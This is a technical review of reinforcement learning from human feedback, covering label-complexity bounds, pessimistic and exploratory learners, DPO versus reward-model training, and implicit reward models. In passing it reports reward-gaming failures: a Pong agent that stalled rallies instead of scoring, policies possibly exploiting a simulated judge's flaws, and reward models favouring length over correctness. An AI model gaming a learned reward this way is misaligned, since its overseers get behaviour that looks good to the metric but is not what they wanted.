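Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many. The range of rewards matters far more, because the number of labels grows as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the Fisher information $p(1-p)$ of the most lopsided comparison possible. The factor $1/\gamma^2$ is 91 for a range of 2, about 3,200 for a range of 4 and 485 million for a range of 10.

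Part of this growth arises because the proof treats every comparison as if it were the most lopsided one. Even in that worst case, standard large-sample theory gives a factor of $1/\gamma$ instead of $1/\gamma^2$, though the growth is still exponential.

The bound is more useful for predicting how the error scales than for deciding how many comparisons to collect. Liu and colleagues' survey lists 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. With one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 labelled prompts, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.35, and $1/\gamma$ is at least 4, so the bound allows an error of at least 1.4 times $C$. If $C$ is about 1, that is nearly as large as the typical gap of 1.6 implied by how often OpenAI's labellers agreed. Reward models work with datasets of this size because only a few directions among the thousands of features matter much, which the bound doesn't account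 for.

Zhu and colleagues also assume that the features stay fixed. When the reward is nonlinear in its parameters, their bound includes a term that more data does not reduce. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that term, provided that the comparisons carry information about every direction in which the parameters could change. A network with billions of parameters cannot meet this condition with 100,000 comparisons, because each comparison covers only one direction. The theory therefore still gives no useful guarantee for reward models as engineers usually train them.

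### When the best-fitting reward gives a bad policy

A small average error on the compared pairs does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has four responses and two features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

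Suppose people compare A with B thousands of times but B with C only once, and the judge has a 27% chance of preferring B to C. If the judge prefers B, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight. A or B then gets the highest score, and a policy that picks it loses at least 1 compared with D. The comparisons of A with B can't correct this mistake because both have the first feature, so it cancels. The average loss is at least 0.27 however many times people compare A with B.

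The remedy is a pessimistic learner, which keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the labels and scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of those sets gives it, relative to a reference response. With C as the reference, after 10,000 comparisons of A with B, the learner knows the second weight to within about 0.04, so D's pessimistic score is about 0.06. The first weight is estimated from only one label and could easily be negative, so A and B score well below zero and the learner chooses D.

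Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times the product of the error bound above and a coverage term. This term is large when the best policy depends on features that seldom differ between the compared responses. If a feature differs in only one comparison in a hundred, the term is about 10, and making up for it takes a hundred times as many labels. The comparisons don't have to cover every policy. If they cover the best policy badly but another one well, the learner is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as that other policy. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage by more than a constant factor.

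Zhu and colleagues see this as a justification for the KL penalty, but the penalty is not equivalent to pessimism. In the example, if people compared A and B so often because the starting policy mostly produced those two, a KL penalty would keep the new policy close to the two worst responses. Coverage depends on which differences people have judged, and a response can be common in the data even if nobody has tested its most important feature.

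### Do complicated environments need more labels?

In a task with many steps, the learner also has to find out what its actions do. Earlier algorithms with guarantees collected new behaviour and new labels together, so an environment with more states needed more of both. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two:

1. The agent explores without labels and learns a model of how the environment responds.
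2. Using this model, it searches for pairs of policies whose expected features differ in directions that earlier pairs have covered least, and runs each pair once.
3. People compare all the resulting pairs of runs, in a single round if convenient.
4. The learner fits the reward and trains a policy on it.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, this method needs on the order of $\kappa^2 d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. An earlier algorithm needed $(|S|^2|A|\,d + \kappa^2 d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ labels in an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 features and $\kappa = 10$, the first term of that sum is 100 million and the second is 10,000. With the newer method, people need to label only the smaller amount of experience, although the agent still has to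 gather the larger amount. The number of labels also rises steeply with the length of the task, which both formulas omit.

Learning about the environment's dynamics can still reduce the number of labels needed, as it does in REED, because it can give the learner better features. Zhan and colleagues' theorem, in which the number of labels doesn't depend on the dynamics, assumes the learner already has features in which the reward is linear. Without such features, the learner could always use a separate feature for each combination of state and action, but in the example that raises $d$ to 10,000 and $d^2$ from 100 to 100 million. REED makes $d$ smaller by learning features from the dynamics.

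Zhan and colleagues also reduce $\kappa$, by having people compare two actions in the same state, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, instead of two whole runs. In a 100-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, the totals of two runs can differ by 100, which makes $\kappa$ extremely large. The gap between two actions is only the reward lost through one mistake, and for a gap of at most 2, $\kappa$ is 9.5. But this requires judges who can foresee the consequences of an action under the best policy, much as the regret model does.

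### Borrowing from ordinary reinforcement learning

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, build an interface that uses comparisons to supply an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm with numerical rewards. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the comparisons so far. When the algorithm requests the reward for a run and these functions nearly agree on it, the interface returns their value without asking anyone. Otherwise, people compare the run with one fixed reference run several times. The interface then uses the inverse of the link function to convert the share of votes into a reward gap, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

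The algorithm then needs exactly as many interactions with the environment as it would with a true reward, provided it tolerates small errors in the reward values. The number of questions people must answer depends on how complex the set of possible rewards is, and does not increase with how much experience the algorithm collects. For linear rewards, it grows roughly as $d^2$. By these two measures, learning from preferences is only slightly harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.

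The result requires a known link function whose slope stays above a minimum $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues prove that if the link function is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even with only two candidates. The same is true when the judge never errs, for the reason given earlier for errorless rankings. Zhang and Ying's method does not need a known link function, partly because people compare whole batches of behaviour.

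The number of questions also contains a factor of $1/\alpha^2$, which for the Bradley–Terry model with rewards that range over 10 points is the same 485 million as before. The claim of "small or no extra costs" in the paper's abstract therefore holds for interaction with the environment, but it holds for questions to people only when the range of rewards is small. The fixed reference run makes this worse in practice because it comes from a random policy. As the agent improves, its runs will beat the reference nearly every time, and the answers will become less informative.

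### Escaping the exponential

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one above) traces the exponential to such one-sided comparisons. Suppose two good responses are better than a weak reference by 8 and 10 points. In 10,000 comparisons with the reference, the first would lose about three times and the second perhaps once or not at all, so even that many labels for each would barely distinguish them. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough to identify it.

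The SE-POPO algorithm therefore replaces the opponent in stages. It trains a policy to beat responses from a fixed opponent, makes that policy the next opponent, and repeats this about $R$ times. Comparisons with even a weak opponent show which responses are clearly better than its own, so each stage raises the reward by a roughly constant amount. Within each stage, the algorithm also favours responses that could plausibly have a high chance of winning, so it tries responses whose quality is still uncertain.

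The number of labels in their bound grows as $R^7$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. This is the first guarantee of its kind to be polynomial in the range. In older analyses, the error in the reward could be $e^R$ times the error in the preferences, which multiplies the number of labels needed by $e^{2R}$. Ignoring constants, $R^7$ is smaller than $e^{2R}$ once $R$ exceeds about 6.6, where the worst response would beat the best about once in 740 comparisons. At $R = 10$, $R^7$ is 10 million and $e^{2R}$ is about 485 million. The main theorem assumes that the probability of preference is itself linear in known features, which fits awkwardly with the logistic curve, but an appendix extends the theorem to more general models.

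SE-POPO brought only a small gain in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where a reward model judged the responses. After three rounds, it won 73.3% of comparisons on new prompts, against 72.4% for a standard method without active exploration, and its answers were slightly longer. A separate test supports the explanation better. When both responses came from the latest policy, the trained model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% when one response always came from the starting model. Chen and colleagues report a much larger difference in average reward, though two of the figures appear to be swapped in their table.

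*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also obtains a bound that is polynomial in every parameter, by choosing comparisons that target the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Its proof covers only a single fixed set of responses, with no prompts. The paper also proves that some earlier optimistic methods, which add a bonus to uncertain responses so that the policy tries them, can explore inefficiently.

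Other recent work drops the bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses a learner that samples from the policy that looks best under its current reward model. This works because the KL penalty keeps the policy from ruling out any response that the reference policy gives, so the learner still explores. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that such a learner's regret, its total shortfall over $T$ rounds, grows only about as fast as $(\log T)^2$. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives conditions under which regret stays bounded however large $T$ gets. Under these conditions, every policy the learner might choose is either optimal or worse by at least some fixed amount, so the learner eventually stops making mistakes.

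These results still include an exponential dependence, but on a different quantity. The bound in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* contains a factor of $\eta e^{2\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the inverse of the KL penalty's strength. The factor is about 7 for a penalty of 1 and nearly 5 billion for a penalty of 0.1. With a weak penalty, the policy can almost stop producing some responses, so sampling provides little information about them.

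### Which questions are worth asking?

A pair on which judges split evenly gives about 25 times as much Fisher information as one on which 99% of them agree (0.25 against 0.0099). But a learner that looked only for even splits would waste many of its questions on pairs like "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where judges also split evenly but the learner gains nothing from their choices.

In the linear model, one comparison provides the information $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ about the weights, where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features and $p$ is the probability that the person prefers the first response. If the responses are equivalent, $z$ is zero and the comparison provides no information. A useful comparison needs both an uncertain result and a difference between the responses whose value the learner doesn't yet know.

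With more complex reward models, the learner can keep many candidate models and compare their predictions. Let $p$ be one candidate's predicted probability that the first response wins, and $\bar p$ the average over candidates. The variance of the next answer splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The first part is the judge's noise, which would remain even if the learner knew the true reward. The second is the learner's uncertainty. If every candidate predicts 50%, the first part is 0.25 and the second is zero. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the noise is 0.09 and the uncertainty is 0.16. One answer then changes the odds between the two groups from 1:1 to 9:1.

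Choosing pairs with a large $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ avoids both kinds of useless question. When the candidates disagree only slightly, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is approximately $[p(1-p)]^2$ times the variance in the predicted reward gap, so it is zero when they predict the same gap and tiny when the winner is obvious. The method detects uncertainty only where the candidates disagree. If all of them have learned to reward length instead of correctness, they will agree, and the method will never select the comparison that would expose the mistake.

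### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues chose questions this way in 2017. They trained three reward models, generated ten times as many pairs of video clips as they needed, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated control tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons take less than an hour.

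In their best-known demonstration, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips without a hand-written reward function, using 900 comparisons, also in less than an hour. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, and each result with human feedback on the standard tasks comes from a single run. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved on most of the seven games but failed to finish the first level of Q*bert.

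Most of the saving came from fitting a reward model rather than from choosing comparisons well. On some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random, and the researchers called their method a crude approximation. The timing of the feedback mattered more. The reward model captured only part of the true reward when all the labels came from the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. This is the coverage problem again, since the early comparisons contained little of the later policy's behaviour.

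### Can 20,000 labels do the work of 200,000?

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both ideas, fresh comparisons and informative questions, on a language model. To compare four algorithms, they started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used 200,000 different prompts on subjects from writing to mathematics. They collected one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64.

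| Algorithm | Which responses it compares | When it updates the models |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting policy | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two from the most recently trained policy | Every 400 batches, from scratch |
| Online | A random two of 16 from the current policy | After every batch |
| Information-directed | The two of those 16 with the most uncertain outcome | After every batch |

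The score was the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what the offline algorithm achieved with 200,000. The periodic algorithm would not yet have made its first update at that point, because it updates only after 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier gains from active exploration were two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

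The reward model has 100 small networks attached to measure uncertainty. Each combines a trainable part with a random part that never changes. The random parts make the networks' predictions differ where there are few labels, and training brings the predictions closer together where there are many. For each prompt, the algorithm calculates the variance of the 100 predicted probabilities for every pair among the 16 responses, then selects the pair with the highest variance for labeling. The additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

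In one of their examples, the prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." But all 100 networks take the same features from the main model as input, so they can't capture uncertainty about the features themselves. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

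The other innovation solved a problem with frequent updates. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The basic update raises or lowers each response's probability according to a signal, which is the response's predicted chance of beating another response minus one half. If one response has a predicted 70% chance of winning, its signal is +0.2 and the other's is −0.2. The fix, called an affirmative nudge, is to add a small positive number to every signal. A nudge of 0.05 would change these signals to +0.25 and −0.15.

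The nudge prevented the collapse without slowing learning the way a lower learning rate would. One plausible reason is that making a response less likely shifts probability to other responses that nobody has examined. With the nudge, the two signals add up to more than zero, so training on balance makes the responses the policy already gives more likely.

The tenfold gain was measured entirely with simulated labels. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, scored both responses, and the simulator used those scores to sample a choice from the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers chose a larger model so that its preferences would be more complex than anything the 9-billion-parameter model could represent. But the simulator's noise is purely random and has exactly the form the learner assumes. Real judges also tire, disagree and share biases. If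 they share a bias, a learner that needs a tenth of the labels to learn their preferences will probably also learn the bias from fewer labels.

The final win rates came from the same simulator, so the experiment can't distinguish better answers from answers that exploit the simulator's flaws, a form of overoptimisation. The offline algorithm is also a weak baseline, because all its comparisons come from the starting policy. An online learner also needs judges available throughout training. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, with an update to the models after each.

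The paper's 1,000-fold gain in label efficiency is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to each algorithm's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, then extended both curves. They project that the information-directed algorithm with 1 million labels would match the offline algorithm with 1 billion, which is 5,000 times as many labels as the offline algorithm received.

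The projection depends heavily on the ratio of the two exponents $b$. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the information-directed exponent must be about 2.2 times the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison. No experiment has come near the range where this could be checked.

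## What does training on a learned reward add to the labels themselves?

A reward model's only information about what people want comes from its labels and its pretraining. When the policy later generates millions of responses and the reward model scores them, no person looks at them, so the scores add no new information about what people want. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, the rule that a computation on data can lose information about the data's source but cannot add any. Training the policy on a reward model should therefore do no better than fitting it to the labels directly.

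Two-stage training, which fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the policy on that reward, often does better in practice than fitting the policy directly to the labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which it did. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that variants without a reward model did worse.

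### Fitting the policy straight to the labels

The best-known direct method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They start from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. For a single prompt $x$, the policy should maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

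Now define a policy that multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

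and substituting that into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first part does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A 80% of the time and B 20%, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The formula multiplies B's probability by $e^2 = 7.39$, which gives weights of 0.8 and 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, $Z = 2.28$, shows that the best policy gives A 35% of the time and B 65%.

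With a real language model nobody can calculate $Z$, because the sum runs over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both. In the example, the log-ratio term is −0.41 for A and 0.59 for B. Adding $\beta\log Z = 0.41$ to each would recover the rewards of 0 and 1, but the gap is 1 either way. Rafailov and colleagues therefore drop the normalising term and put the policy where the reward model used to be:

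$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big).$$

Each gradient step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the same weighting as in reward model training. In experiments, removing this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

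Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function has an equivalent of this form, which differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. DPO needs no sampling during training and no separate reward model in memory. In their 2023 tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did as well as PPO or better.

### When the two routes lead to the same policy

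Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning produces the same policy as DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labels. The main condition is that the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy can through its log-ratios. Fitting either one then means searching the same set of functions by the same criterion, so both fits give the same function. DPO already stores that function as a policy, and reinforcement learning converts the reward model into the same policy. The result holds for any number of labels and any coverage, but it assumes that both optimisations are exact and that the policy network can represent DPO's best solution.

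If the networks are too limited for this, the two methods can come apart. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out the direction, assuming unlimited data:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | Same result | DPO at least as good |
| Policy network cannot | Two-stage training at least as good | Either may win; a tie if both have the same limits |

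When only the policy network is too limited, two-stage training still finds the best policy that the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose log-ratios best predict the comparisons, which can be worse. When only the reward model is too limited, two-stage training passes the reward model's errors on to the policy, and DPO avoids them. Shi and colleagues saw both patterns with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, after freezing half of the policy's layers in one test and most of the reward model's layers in another.

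*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* reaches similar conclusions for simpler models with a limited number of labels. The error of two-stage training depends on the number of reward features, while DPO's error depends on the number of policy features. If no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, two-stage training has a constant error that more data doesn't remove, but DPO can reduce that error by adjusting $\beta$.

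RLHF and DPO also treat responses outside the dataset differently. Suppose the reference policy gives only A or B, never C, and people compare A with B. RLHF's KL penalty is infinite for any policy that ever gives C. The DPO loss depends only on how probable A and B are, so a policy that gives C 90% of the time can still minimise it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that DPO's solutions include all of RLHF's and some others. It also reports that GPT-4 judged PPO's responses better than DPO's on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty on C would be finite, but the DPO loss would still contain no comparison involving C.

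### An experiment designed to show no difference

Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce the conditions of their theorem in an experiment. They trained Pythia language models on the Reddit summarisation task from Stiennon and colleagues. The policy and the reward model started from the same network and learned from the same human comparisons, and the reward model had only one extra layer.

They used DPO as the optimiser for both routes. For the offline route, they applied it to the human comparisons. For the online route, they generated 25 summaries for each prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and applied DPO to the best and worst. The comparison is cleaner because only the training pairs differ, although this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual PPO form.

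The online policy's win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was still about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when training used smaller fractions of the labels. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same labels as that policy.

They went through the possible explanations one at a time.

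More training does not explain the online route's advantage, because both routes took the same number of gradient steps. A second pass of offline DPO also helped less than an online round of the same length.

Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies without GPT-4o, by how well they fitted the human comparisons plus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The online policies still did better, which suggests that their advantage wasn't just a quirk of GPT-4o as the judge.

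**Staying closer to the reference policy** probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of training on a learned reward, although earlier theory had suggested that offline methods fail to keep the policy close to its starting point. Both routes here used the same form of penalty, and other researchers had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closes only part of the gap.

Extra samples don't seem to help by making optimisation easier. They could do this without carrying new information, much as a few more filled-in squares make a sudoku easier when its solution was already unique, but then more samples should help more. Adding prompts from another dataset nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate.

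Reward models might make better use of comparisons between many different models' outputs. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset that contained only summaries from the starting policy, labeled by GPT-4o. Adding a round of online training after offline DPO still improved performance.

In that last experiment, however, an online round from the *starting* policy only matched offline DPO. The paper considers this unsurprising, since the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of summary. Yet in the main experiment, the same procedure had clearly beaten offline DPO. Most likely, part of that original gap arose because the human comparisons involved other models' summaries, so the offline policy learned from text unlike its own.

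The tests did find a difference in generalisation. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons better than a policy used as a reward model, and was better at picking the best of many new summaries. But both had started from the same network and seen the same data, so the difference still needs explaining.

### A judge may be simpler than a writer

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that judging is often easier than doing. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while finding one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. Computer scientists call this difference a generation–verification gap.

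The same thing happens inside a language model, because the policy has to choose each token before it knows how the response will end. Suppose a response has two tokens, $\beta = 1$, and the reward is 2 if the second token is "yes" and 0 otherwise. The reward model needs one fact, which has nothing to do with the first token. Now suppose the reference policy continues with "yes" half the time after the first token "well", but only a tenth of the time after "but". The value of each opening is the logarithm of the average of $e^{r}$ over its continuations:

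$$\log(0.5\,e^2 + 0.5) = 1.43, \qquad \log(0.1\,e^2 + 0.9) = 0.49.$$

The best policy therefore raises the odds of "well" over "but" by a factor of $e^{0.94}$, about 2.6, even though the reward doesn't depend on the first token. This policy combines the reward with all the tendencies of the reference policy, and DPO has to learn that combination from the comparisons. In two-stage training, the reward model has to learn only the simple rule from the comparisons, and the policy can learn the rest by generating text and having it scored.

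This also explains where the extra knowledge comes from. Neural networks tend to find simple functions first, so the reward model is likely to be simple, and the second stage searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward. The networks' inductive bias therefore adds an assumption that the true reward is simple, which helps only where it is true. With unlimited labels, the assumption would no longer be needed, and the gap should close.

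Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for two-token responses with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward for the first token. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of a reward model can fall to about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's cannot fall below the order of $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these are $69/n$ and $1000/n$, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many labels, ignoring constants. Reaching the lower error requires searching through possible sets of features, which is impractical at scale. For a computationally efficient method, they guarantee only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than their lower bound for DPO at the large $n$ where that bound applies. Their experiment is more persuasive. With between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models beat DPO's implicit ones, by a larger margin when there were fewer labels.

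Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the gap between judging and writing. In one test, they limited summaries to two words, which left little to plan, and an online round improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, a version of the word-overlap metric that accounts for word order. A model would have to know the human-written reference to judge summaries by this metric, and a model that knew the reference could copy it. The online round gave no improvement in this test.

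Both results matched the explanation's predictions, and no rival explanation predicted both. The ROUGE-L test is the weaker of the two because a reward model that has never seen the reference for a new post can't score summaries of that post accurately. An inaccurate reward model wouldn't help, whatever causes the usual gap.

### Does learning to judge require learning to write?

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this account. It compares an explicit reward model, which has a scalar head, with the implicit one in every DPO policy, whose score is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If implicit models are less accurate because they must also learn to write good responses, a policy that can't write them should score responses inaccurately.

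An implicit reward model can provably score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the policy's chance of producing a correct response rises by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$. The factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the new policy may still succeed only once in 45 million attempts. The score depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy, so a correct response can score well and still be very unlikely.

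Razin and colleagues tested whether training finds such a solution using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, a 1-billion-parameter implicit model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. The implicit model could not generate a single correct route, even for networks in its training data.

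Their own explanation is that implicit models depend too much on exact wording. If the hidden states stay fixed, a training step on one pair changes an explicit model's score for another response in proportion to

$$h(\bar x,\bar y)^\top\big(h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so their scores rise together. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Tokens compete for probability, so making "I agree" more likely can make "That's my view too" less likely.

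In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of model were perfectly accurate on those phrases. The explicit models were also perfect on paraphrases, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far below chance. The next table gives accuracies on larger datasets, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

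| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Other mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Wording clearly matters, but it doesn't explain everything, since the implicit models trained on chat did better on mathematics and code, a result Razin and colleagues leave unexplained. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds explicit models more accurate at labelling newly generated responses, which is what they are used for in two-stage training.

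The two explanations are partly compatible. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may help explain why DPO produces worse policies, but they deny that it explains why implicit reward models are less accurate. That still removes some of the support for Swamy and colleagues' view, because they had counted the difference in accuracy as evidence for it.

The accounts differ most on very short responses. Swamy and colleagues expect no gap, because there is nothing to plan. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed hidden states, an implicit model does no better than chance on tokens it has never seen in training, while an explicit one can still succeed. The results on two-word summaries favour Swamy and colleagues, though perhaps only because the new summaries reused words from the training data. Two-word summaries with deliberately unfamiliar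 vocabulary would be a fairer test, but neither group reports one.

Fresh human labels do add information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies DPO when each round uses new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Each update improves the policy, so the next comparisons cover the best responses better, which makes the next update more accurate. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, this method needs a number of labels proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whereas any method limited to the starting policy's responses may need a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, those factors are 4.6 and 10,000.

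### What the method delivers in practice

Training on comparisons can teach a system to do things people can't demonstrate, as with the simulated robot's backflip. Rafailov and colleagues found similar evidence for text. In their summarisation tests, further training to imitate the preferred summaries brought no significant improvement, but training on the comparisons produced summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones 57% of the time with PPO and 61% with DPO. Comparisons can provide this advantage over demonstrations with a separate reward model, as in PPO, or without one, as in DPO.

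A learned reward is most useful where no single answer is correct. Liu and colleagues say safety, politeness, tone and creativity are hard to teach by example for this reason. Where a program can check the answer, engineers now tend to use the program instead. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is 1 if the code passes its tests or the answer to a mathematical problem matches the known answer, and 0 if not, so this method needs no human comparisons or reward model.

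The same optimiser can be used with both kinds of reward. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four programs pass their tests, the rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Unlike PPO, GRPO needs no second network to estimate the expected reward.

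Reward models are also used outside reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues list labelling pairs for DPO, choosing the best of several responses to a user's question, and filtering training data, for which they cite the technical reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do. In AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons, and people may contribute only written instructions on what to prefer. A rubric breaks such instructions into separate criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses rubric-based comparisons to train models on tasks without checkable answers, such as fiction. The trained model beat its starting version 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. The larger model's greater improvement was in line with the paper's expectations, because earlier work on checkable tasks had found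 that the gap between judging and writing ability widens as models grow.

In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning on a 20-billion-parameter judge's scores beat imitation of a 120-billion-parameter model's answers on every benchmark, and imitation also made the trained model worse at mathematics. So a small model's scores can be more useful for training than a much larger model's answers, as the generation–verification explanation would suggest.

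How good the judge must be depends on the task. For Reddit summaries, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as useful as one the same size as the policy. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which deals with mathematical answers that are hard to verify, having a 1.7-billion-parameter policy learn to judge its own responses gave no improvement, so the main experiments train the same policy with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Judges trained on that policy's responses also worked better than those trained on other models' responses.

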